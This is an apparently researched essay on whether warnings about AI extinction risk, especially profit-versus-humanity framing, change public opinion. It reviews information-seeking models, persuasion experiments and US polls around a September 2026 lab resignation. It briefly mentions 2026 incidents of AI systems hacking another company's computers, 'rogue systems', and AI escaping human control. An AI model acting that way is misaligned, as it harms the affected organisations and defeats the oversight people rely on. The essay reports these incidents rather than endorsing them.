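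Smoking had also already killed people when "truth" began, so the campaign could cite a death toll. By the last survey, about three-quarters of the pupils in the study by Davis and colleagues thought that smoking a pack a day was risky. The campaign strengthened a belief that most of its audience shared. A newcomer may never have considered that AI could cause human extinction, and campaigners have no death toll to show them. The incidents of 2026 help, but a system that hacks into another company's computers is far less dangerous than one that kills everyone.

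Campaigners also can't honestly borrow the most successful message from the climate experiment, because it depended on a scientific consensus and on the debate being fake. Many AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, which is alarming but isn't agreement that the danger is real. Yann LeCun and other sceptics have technical reasons for their view. A reader who was told that the whole disagreement was an industry trick could stop trusting the campaigner after finding just one independent sceptic.

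Teenagers could also act on "truth" that evening by refusing a cigarette, and feel rebellious doing it. Giving up a chatbot barely changes the risk of extinction, so AI campaigners mainly need people to support laws. The evaluations of "truth" provide little evidence about whether a campaign can win that support. Slater pointed out that researchers had hardly studied whether such campaigns make the public more favourable to tobacco control policy, although he thought the campaigns probably kept the subject on politicians' minds. The evidence on oil and drinks companies is more relevant here, but discouraging.

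AI companies may also have a better answer to the accusation than Philip Morris did. Philip Morris tested replies to the "truth" campaign on focus groups, including "It is wrong to teach kids to hate", and found that the most effective was to publicise its own work to prevent youth smoking. That defence lasted about a year, until the foundation presented evidence that the company's own "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign made teenagers more likely to smoke. AI companies employ people who do serious safety research, and even Jacob Coxon, who resigned in protest, didn't call that work fake. Such research could reassure a newcomer who has read only that the companies are greedy, but one who has also read why it may be inadequate would know what to ask about it.

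## Whether newcomers who learn more become more worried

Campaigners who defend a crude first text by saying that readers will look further are predicting that a fair number will do so and that what those readers learn will worry them. Researchers have gathered some evidence on each prediction, but they have not followed the same people through both steps, and none set out to test the profit-versus-humanity frame.

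### What makes people look things up

In 1999 the communication researchers Robert Griffin, Sharon Dunwoody and Kurt Neuwirth proposed the Risk Information Seeking and Processing model, which tries to explain why some people read up on a danger while others ignore it. The main idea is that people have a rough sense of how much they know about a risk and how much they need to know, and they search when they feel they fall short:

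information insufficiency = knowledge needed − knowledge held

Both quantities are people's own estimates, so someone who is badly misinformed but thinks she understands the subject has no gap between them. The model also includes other influences, such as the emotions a risk arouses, whether people think the available sources are good, whether they feel able to find and follow the information, and what they believe others expect them to know (the informational subjective norm).

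The formula helps explain how a story about greed could satisfy the curiosity it creates. Suppose, using invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, that a newcomer rates her knowledge of the dangers of AI at 10 and the knowledge she needs at 15, a gap of 5. A text that alarms her raises the knowledge she thinks she needs to 60. If it leaves her feeling that she has heard only the start of the story, she might rate her own knowledge at 25, which gives a gap of 35. If it leaves her feeling that greed explains everything, she might rate her knowledge at 55. Her gap is then 5 again, although she is much more alarmed.

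The model has decent general support. Yang, Aloe and Feeley (2014), in *Risk Information Seeking And Processing Model*, combined the results of earlier studies and found the model useful for predicting who searches and who reads carefully. Current knowledge and the expectations of others alone accounted for much of the variation. A later meta-analysis of 50 studies, *Reduced Risk Information Seeking Model (RISK)* (2022), found that the expectations of others had the largest effect, followed by how much people felt they needed to know and how much they thought they already knew. These last two mattered more when people saw the risk as personally relevant.

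These results fit poorly with the looking-further view. Reading that companies are greedy doesn't obviously make people feel that their friends expect them to understand AI, and it presents the danger more as public wrongdoing than as something personal. But outrageous stories are easy to pass on, and someone whose friends keep sending her such stories may start to feel that she ought to know more.

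The correlations may also exaggerate what a writer can achieve by making people feel ignorant. People who search end up knowing more, so knowledge could be a result of searching as well as a cause. In *Risk Information Seeking and Processing Model*, an overview co-written by two of the model's creators, Dong, Griffin and colleagues (2024) call for measures that match the definitions of the model's main ideas. They also call for more research on the beliefs and attitudes that follow a search, which matter most to campaigners.

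Public scandals over substandard vaccines offer a rough parallel to stories about reckless AI companies. The Communication Initiative describes how parents afterwards searched for and shared information on social media about their lack of trust in domestic vaccines. The substandard vaccines posed little actual risk, but the researchers worried that a lack of accurate information could make more people hesitant about vaccination. The scandals prompted people to search, but much of what they looked for and shared was about whom to distrust. A newcomer angry at AI companies could easily do the same without coming across the extinction argument.

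### What people typed into Google

Extinction ranked last in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. They also compared worldwide Google searches for three phrases between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" grew slightly but stayed very low, apart from a peak when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. Stories about people who killed themselves after talking to chatbots drew far more interest.

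| Search phrase | Peaks | What was in the news |
|---|---|---|
| "AI extinction" | Late May 2023 | The one-sentence statement |
| | August 2025 (smaller) | The death of Adam Raine, aged 16 |
| "AI suicide" | April 2023 | The death of a man in Belgium |
| | October 2024 | The death of Sewell Setzer, aged 14 |
| | August 2025 | The death of Adam Raine |
| "AI regulation" | Late August 2025 | The death of Adam Raine |

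The first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, had little effect on searches for "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues think the small rise in August 2025 was a by-product of interest in Adam Raine's death.

Supporters of the profit-versus-humanity frame could find some encouragement in the searches about Adam Raine's death. His death led to a lawsuit, so people were searching for a story with a victim and an accused company, and searches for regulation rose at the same time. But a teenager's death would probably have drawn attention without any mention of profit, and hardly any of the extra searches were for extinction.

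The comparison also has technical limits. Google Trends scales its figures to the busiest point on the chart, so a line near the bottom could still represent a lot of people. Somebody frightened by an article about AI might search for "will AI kill us" or the name of the person who gave the warning, or go straight to YouTube or a chatbot. People who searched for "AI suicide" may only have wanted news of a death they had heard about. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative, since search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

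Search data from the summer of 2025 give another reason for caution. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August and returned to their earlier trend the next day. One commenter suggested that a European consultation about high-risk AI systems, launched on 6 June, might be responsible, but conceded that the date of the drop didn't fit well. Public interest seldom rises and falls that abruptly. Automated searches or a change in Google's methods could have produced the same pattern, and someone who saw only the rise might have credited a successful campaign.

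Nobody appears to have published search figures for September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the danger of extinction suddenly received wide news coverage. However, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million.

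Leike had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is very close to the profit-versus-humanity frame. Coxon accused his employer of much the same thing and reached at least sixteen times as many people as Leike did, so the accusation can't explain the difference in reach. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right, because by September the public had already turned against data centres.

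He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Such a cascade can form around a true warning as well as a false one. In a related process, the information cascade, people see that many others have accepted a claim and stop relying on their own judgement. Newcomers could then come to believe that AI threatens humanity without looking anything up.

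Social pressure could also have sent people searching. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries about AI coming to a boil "inside the office and around the dinner table". Someone whose colleagues are all discussing whether AI will kill everyone probably feels she should have an opinion, and the meta-analysis of 50 studies found that this sort of expectation was the strongest predictor of searching. The pressure was probably unusually strong that month. But people who searched for Evan Hubinger's name could easily have found the theory that he was selling something. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely treated his post as either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing.

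### An experiment on the wish to know more

The most direct evidence on searching comes from an Oxford master's dissertation. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if somebody misused it or it got out of control. One covered only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

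People who had read the frightening article or the hopeful one were more likely than the control group to say they would seek out more information in the next six months and start a conversation about the risks. The effects were fairly small. People who felt more fear or more hope also reported stronger intentions.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger more than the others did, which is some evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' theory that people protect themselves from reminders of death by dismissing them. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the existential risk extremely low, and 9% of them called it extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which offset part of the effect of the fear.

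Johanna's experiment tested fear and hope, but not anger, which is the main emotion the profit-versus-humanity frame adds. Anger might also make people want to know more if any strong emotion does. A commenter on her post pointed out that she used only one article for each mood, so some other difference between the articles could have mattered. She asks readers to be cautious because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

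The experiment also measured only what people intended to do. The studies of searching therefore support only the conclusion that reading about the danger makes people a little more willing to look further. They don't show whether a story about profit adds to that willingness, or what share of readers actually search. The result of the invented comparison of a thousand readers depended on that share.

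### An evening at Harvard

There is more evidence about what happens when people hear the extinction argument. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spoke with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, for 35 minutes and took audience questions. Kestin raised objections, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

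They asked people for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely without outside interference. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 20–40% or 40–60%. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median answer rose from the range around 50% to the one around 70%, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people said they had known about the argument beforehand:

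| Earlier knowledge | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all about it, and the totals imply that this person's estimate went up too.

Nine of the 15 people who knew a little raised their estimates. If the evening had no effect, and anyone who changed their answer was equally likely to move up or down, the chance that all nine would move up is

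(1/2)⁹ = 1/512 ≈ 0.002.

Random wavering is therefore a poor explanation. The same calculation for the self-described experts gives (1/2)² = 1/4, because only two of the ten changed their answers. Those two may each have moved down by only one range. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. That is plausible, but two people are weak evidence for it.

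The calculation for the newcomers rules out chance but not other explanations. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed. If none of those 40 had raised their estimates, the share who did would fall from 33% to 22%. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper, so he had an interest in the result.

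The table may also make newcomers look more persuadable than they were, because Kestin and Soares asked about earlier knowledge only in the second survey. Someone who had just heard many surprising arguments might decide she had known only "a little", while someone who had heard nothing surprising might rate her earlier knowledge more highly.

The audience wasn't typical either. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The figure was 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Someone who idly looks up AI after reading one article about greedy companies is likely to start out much less worried and less patient.

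One result from the first survey counts against a simple version of the looking-further view. If learning about the argument generally made people more worried, those who already knew a lot should have arrived with higher estimates than those who knew little, but earlier knowledge had no significant relationship with the first estimates. After the event, the people who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more. Newcomers who come to such an event may be unusually anxious, which could hide a real effect of learning. But the result doesn't fit well with the idea that newcomers' extra worry is a first step towards what better-informed people think.

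AI researchers gave much lower answers than this audience. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would go largely unchecked, and AI advanced a lot between the two surveys. People who think AI is very dangerous may also avoid working on it. Still, a campaigner can't assume that everyone who learns enough about AI will become as worried as Soares's audience.

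The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates. On a five-point scale, confidence rose by 0.8 points among people who had known a little, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares think this shows that people had gained clarity, but an hour with one advocate, even a well-questioned one, is a weak basis for certainty about the future of humanity. Greater confidence could also discourage further reading, because people who feel that they now understand a subject feel less need to learn more.

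### Articles, videos and three-minute explainers

Other researchers have found similar changes in people who didn't choose to attend a talk. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants to raise public awareness of the danger, began surveying people in December 2022. In its first study, described in *Paper Summary*, it gave 500 Americans and Dutch people an article or video about the risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. When asked to list three events that could cause extinction, an average of 40% ranked AI higher after reading or watching, or mentioned it for the first time.

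A second study in April 2023 covered 350 Americans, with 50 for each article or video. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the average estimate rose in all seven groups. The largest rise, 11 points, came from Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, the same blunt text that started John Sherman's career as a campaigner. Another *Time* article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised the average by only about 4 points. Readers' trust in the magazine can't easily explain that difference, so the content may well have mattered. With only 50 readers for each article, some of the difference could also be luck.

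One article, from Salon, came fairly close to the profit-versus-humanity frame. It called human-level AI a giant risk in its headline and asked why society was leaving it to technology chief executives. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the article raised awareness of AI as a cause of extinction considerably more than a Washington Post article of similar length. This is only mildly encouraging for people who want to criticise the companies, because the two articles differed in many other ways, and questioning whether chief executives should be in charge isn't the same as accusing them of risking everyone's lives for money.

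The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys had no control group either, so they probably exaggerate how much people changed their minds. The measure of awareness grouped people who moved AI down their lists with people who didn't change them, so it couldn't show how many reacted against the warning. The averages do include people who lowered their estimates. Participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and a commenter on the Observatory's first study pointed out that the panel's members are educated and liberal, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

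Noah Wilson's pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, has a different problem because its scale allowed for larger increases in concern than decreases. Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to one of four short texts, then asked whether it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. He scored "less concerned" as −1, "no change" as 0, and three levels of "more concerned" as 1, 2 and 3.

| Text | Average time spent | Average change in concern |
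|---|---|---|
| A story about gradually losing control of AI | 4:11 | 1.88 |
| Experts are worried | 1:37 | 1.52 |
| A child hiring someone to run a company | 3:11 | 1.36 |
| AI takes its goals literally | 3:05 | 1.24 |

After reading, 79% said they were more concerned, and the average score was 1.50. But three of the five answers were degrees of "more concerned", so a person who clicked at random would choose one of them 60% of the time and score 1.0 on average. Few people can have clicked at random, since only 2% said they were less concerned, but the unbalanced options would have encouraged anyone unsure to report an increase. Wilson didn't measure concern beforehand, and 20 of the 100 participants were his friends and family.

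The story about losing control did best, but the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant (p = 0.179). The second text mostly told people that experts were worried, while the others tried to show how things could go wrong. Newcomers who look further will find both, and a larger study could show whether explanations of how AI might escape control worry them more than reports of experts' fears.

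After talking with friends and family, Wilson came to think that people are sceptical because they don't understand the risks, rather than because they really disagree about them. If he is right, learning more should reliably make people more worried. The experiments with control groups give his view some support. But Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines had a small effect, which is another reason to suspect that the surveys without control groups exaggerate how much learning more worries people.

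It is fairly safe to conclude that newcomers who read or hear the case for extinction risk usually become somewhat more worried straight afterwards. The people in these studies read a text that researchers gave them or sat through a talk, so none had to find the argument themselves. A newcomer who searches alone can choose a sceptic's essay or stop at a headline, and no study here measured what such people end up believing.

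### How long the worry lasts

No published follow-up appears to have measured whether people who became more worried about extinction from AI remained so weeks later. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience only immediately before and after the event. They collected no identifying information, which would make it hard to find the same 89 people again. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledged that it had measured only short-term effects and called for longer studies.

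In its first study, the Observatory cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist. If that applied here, the 6.8-point rise from 13.5% to 20.3% would shrink to 3.4 points. That would still be worthwhile for one article or video, but the Observatory didn't test whether the rise lasted. A new belief about AI might fade faster than most because people have few occasions to use it, or more slowly if they keep seeing AI in the news.

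The Existential Risk Observatory's repeated surveys provide indirect evidence. Since December 2022 it has put the question about three possible causes of extinction to new samples of about 300 Americans. According to Otto, in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share who mentioned AI without prompting was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The Observatory then found 34% in the summer of 2026, before Coxon resigned. With samples of this size, that ten-point rise is unlikely to be chance.

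The figure rose between the warnings of spring 2023 and the following April, when it should have fallen if people had simply forgotten them. But each survey questioned different people, and new warnings kept appearing, so awareness could rise even if most individuals forgot each story within a week. The Observatory attributes the latest rise partly to faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue systems. Its question measures only whether people think of AI as a possible cause of extinction, and someone can list it third, after nuclear war and climate change, without being especially worried.

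## What the public believed before and after the warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 became far more explosive, according to Axios, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed it, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." His own estimate of the risk was above 10%, and he said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

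People who followed the subject had heard such figures for years. Axios pointed out that a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty, but that to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The same week, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment at OpenAI, joined its board. He wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better safeguards, and that most people could then die.

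In September 2026, a mass audience saw the profit motive used both to warn about AI and to dismiss a warning. Coxon's post accused companies of gambling with people's lives, while many readers suspected that Hubinger's post was marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. If suspicion of the companies usually makes people dismiss the danger, opinion polls from that month should show some sign of it.

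### Sincere but not trusted

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 American adults that the London firm Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September. About half of them thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, 26% called the warnings marketing, and roughly a quarter chose neither answer.

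The marketing theory was therefore well known but not dominant, even in a week when critics were promoting it heavily. The timing may have helped the companies, because Dario Amodei had called for slower development the day before the survey began, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had endorsed the idea. Respondents who had just heard this had an unusually good reason to think the executives were sincere, since slower development might cost them money.

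The question also presents sincerity and marketing as alternatives. A warning can be both, as critics such as Richard Seymour argue, but a respondent who held that view would have had to pick one.

Some of the 26% who called the warnings marketing probably dismissed the danger, but not all of them did. Landymore reports that 22% of respondents to the same poll saw a very small risk or none. Even if all of them also called the warnings marketing, that leaves about 4% of adults who called them marketing without rating the risk that low. The true share could be much larger, but Politico's published totals don't show how many people gave both answers.

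Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has more to offer on this point. In that national poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. And 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Those groups have to overlap, because together they add up to more than everybody:

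74% + 73% − 100% = 47%.

At least 47% of Americans therefore both distrusted AI leaders and were concerned about human survival. That means at least 64% of those who distrusted the leaders (47 of every 74) were concerned. This is about the best evidence from September that ordinary people can feel both distrust and fear, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust usually leads people to dismiss the risk.

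But it doesn't show that distrust makes people more afraid, because the two totals allow for less fear among the distrustful, more fear, or no relationship. If the overlap were 47%, everyone outside the distrustful group would be concerned, so distrust would go with less fear. If it were 73%, everyone who was concerned would also be distrustful, so distrust would go with much more fear. If the answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 54%.

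A newcomer can believe that Sam Altman is really frightened and still not want him deciding how much risk everyone else should run. Half the public thought AI leaders were sincere and three-quarters didn't trust them, so the Politico and Quinnipiac figures together suggest that at least about a quarter of Americans thought something like this.

Distrust of the companies was also well established before Coxon wrote his post. In a mid-May YouGov survey of 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026), 78% said that giving themselves more power was one of companies' motives for developing AI, and the same proportion said that replacing workers was. When a YouGov AI interviewer asked people to talk about the technology in their own words, 32% raised corporate responsibility, a theme that included profit motives, and most of their comments on it were negative. Polling by Bentley University and Gallup, reported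 by Semafor, found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

So most people were already familiar with the accusation against companies in September, but they may not have known that people inside the companies thought the product could kill everyone.

### Polls that seem to show a surge

To tell whether the warnings changed minds about extinction, we need a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after them. YouGov has the longest series. YouGov (2023) asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs reported another round from late 2024, and YouGov (2026) asked again in spring 2026.

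Other pollsters used their own wording. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll by The Argument, a magazine where Jain directs political data. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) covers a poll from the week after the warnings. The table quotes YouGov's wording and paraphrases the rest.

| Date | Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
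| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 1,989 adults | Same | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | YouGov | 1,110 adults | Same | 36% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% at least somewhat likely |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 adult citizens | Same as April 2023 | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
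| May–June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| *Warnings by Coxon and Hubinger* | | | | |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| 18 September 2026 (published) | CBS News | US adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
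| 30 September 2026 (published) | Quinnipiac University | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The changes in measured belief in extinction are probably not real. Belief fell from 53% in October 2025 to 27% in June 2026, even though AI was getting more capable and more alarming, and then rose to 63% in September. That rise, and the 73% concern figure from the end of the month, are therefore weak evidence that Coxon transformed public opinion.

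The answers differ because the questions differ. Suppose a man thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everybody. He would probably tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. He could sensibly tell Politico that the risk is moderate, or even significant, and he would certainly tell Quinnipiac that he is concerned. He would be counted among the worried only in September, even though his opinion hadn't changed.

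Politico's headline figure also includes the 26% who called the risk "moderate". Without them, 37% thought the risk was significant or that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac's question was also easy to agree with, because Quinnipiac asked about systems that *could potentially* threaten survival, whereas YouGov asked about AI that *will* end the human race.

YouGov's figures for the earlier years show what the numbers do without a famous resignation. They fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, then went back up to 45% by the spring of 2026. The latest of those surveys had a margin of error of 3.8 points. If the one from 2024 had a similar margin, the margin on the difference between them would be

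√(3.8² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.4 points,

so a nine-point rise is probably more than chance. Concern had already recovered before September, and an alarming figure afterwards might have partly continued that rise.

The same question can get different answers depending on where it appears in a survey. In April 2023 it came third in a very short poll. In 2026 it was number 30 in a long questionnaire about AI, after questions on deepfakes, harmful weapons and whether respondents would trust a machine to make decisions about deadly force. Some respondents may have been more worried by then than when they started. More were also unsure, 18% compared with 13% in 2023. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in 2023 and 55% in 2026, which is no real change.

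"Concerned about the possibility" is ambiguous. A person can be concerned because she thinks extinction is likely, or because it would be so terrible that even a tiny chance bothers her. In March 2026 YouGov asked about the end of the human race again, but with "a technology" as the cause instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. Taken literally, that figure should be at least as high as the 45% who were concerned about AI a few weeks later, because AI is a technology. The gap is small enough to be chance, but naming AI may also make the danger easier to picture.

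Quinnipiac asked one question in the same words before and after the warnings. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September the figure was 53%. The big change came in the year before the warnings, with no detectable change in the weeks after them. That isn't strong evidence that the warnings failed, because people can reasonably think that AI is useful in their daily lives and also that future AI might kill them. But it does suggest that the warnings didn't make Americans hostile to AI in general, since that hostility had already grown.

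Much of the fear in September was of people misusing AI, rather than of the outcome in the extinction argument. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A majority could therefore be concerned about human survival while mainly picturing a terrorist or a hostile government. CBS News also found that most Americans feared models would harm people on their own, and that even more feared what people would do with them. A writer who blames reckless companies appeals to this habit of looking for a human culprit. That may make the writer's case easier to follow, but it could also leave readers thinking that better people in charge would solve the problem.

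Opinions about policy also depend on how the question is worded. When Politico offered two choices, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already good enough, and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. The results could differ even if nobody changed their mind in the two weeks between the polls, because people who would choose a pause over full speed may prefer a slowdown when it is offered.

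The later polls add little about extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an Associated Press poll from early October in which 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. At the end of October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Both results are consistent with a public that accepts the danger, but also with one that has responded with redirection and only wants the companies reined in.

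### Believing in extinction and ranking it last

The Argument's poll is unusual because it asked the same voters both whether they believed AI was a threat and how important the issue was to them. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

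If 27% thought extinction was likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI highly, only about 2% thought it was likely and ranked AI highly. The other 4% who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction was likely.

| Voters | Share of all voters | Ranked AI in their top two | Rate within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction likely | 27% | about 2% | about 7% |
| Did not | 73% | about 4% | about 5% |

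People who expected AI to wipe out humanity were barely more likely than others to call AI a leading issue. The published figures are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or zero. Even so, believing in the danger seems to have done very little to make people prioritize AI, and most voters who did prioritize it had some other reason.

Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that AI was even less of a priority for voters. Only 2% called it the most important issue facing the country and another 2% put it second, for a total of 4%, compared with 6% for the environment and climate change and 8% for crime. Axios was wrong by a wide margin about voters' stated priorities when it declared, in its coverage of the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of company reputations, that AI was now "up there with jobs, the economy, immigration and climate change".

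People can believe that AI is likely to cause human extinction without worrying much about it. Some voters may think that nobody can prevent it. Others may expect it to happen long after their own deaths, or may have picked "likely" without much thought because they were asked. In 2023, YouGov also found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

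Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it affect their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters. The September warnings were alarming, but almost everyone still knew of the danger only from reading about it.

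The Associated Press poll from October doesn't show whether this had changed. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said so about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. This suggests that, among things the government might do about AI, people rank control at or near the top. But because respondents could call everything on the list important, the results don't show whether people would put control ahead of rent or health care.

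"Human control" can also mean much less than preventing extinction. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. A person who wants a bank employee to check a computer's decision on her mortgage will also tell a pollster that AI should stay under human control.

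The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed give some idea of what respondents had in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, said his greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher from Utah, complained that the government was going to "allow these companies to do whatever they want". Her complaint fits the part of the frame about companies, but nothing she said in the article suggests that she had taken in the part about human survival. Two interviews can't show how common that is.

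### Liberals changed and conservatives did not

If a message about corporate greed has been spreading the fear of extinction, that fear should have grown most among people who already dislike corporations. At first sight, the polling fits this. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

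A rise of 19 points in one group matters for the country as a whole. In the CBS News survey from May, about 27% of adults called themselves liberal, so the change among liberals would raise the national figure by roughly

0.27 × 19 ≈ 5 points

if nobody else had moved. YouGov's comparison covers three years, however, so it can't show how much of the change came after Coxon's post.

Supporters of the frame have some grounds for claiming credit. Bernie Sanders and Garrison Lovely both spent part of those three years telling the left that AI companies were endangering everybody for money. Liberals were more receptive than conservatives when Engagious tested executives' warnings in July. In an Economist/YouGov survey from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits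 from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

A rival explanation is that Donald Trump took office and embraced AI. He has dismissed warnings about extinction, and he opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Many voters take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they like or dislike. Liberals who knew nothing about AI in 2023 had no party line to follow, but by 2026 they could infer one from Trump's support for it. His support also gave conservatives who might have grown more worried a reason not to.

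The dates fit this explanation fairly well. On the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. describes data from October 2025 in which political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. By March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending the human race. In September the gap between liberals and conservatives was 17 points. The three surveys asked different questions, and party isn't the same as ideology, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the split is recent. Rutgers' surveys also suggest this, since Democrats were more confident about AI than Republicans in late 2024.

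Company reputations offer a better test of the two explanations. If liberals had simply turned against corporations, they should have turned against all the leading AI companies. If they were reacting to Trump, they should have viewed a company that had quarrelled with him more favourably, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it refused to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the Axios Harris poll, the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of OpenAI grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points in 2026, with Republicans more favourable. The gaps for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X also widened, while Anthropic's was 1 point.

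That result favours the explanation about Trump, at least for why the parties now view AI companies differently, but it isn't conclusive. Anthropic is only one company, and it has cultivated a reputation for caution, which may appeal to people who worry about AI whatever they think of the president. Trust in a company is also different from fear that its products will end humanity.

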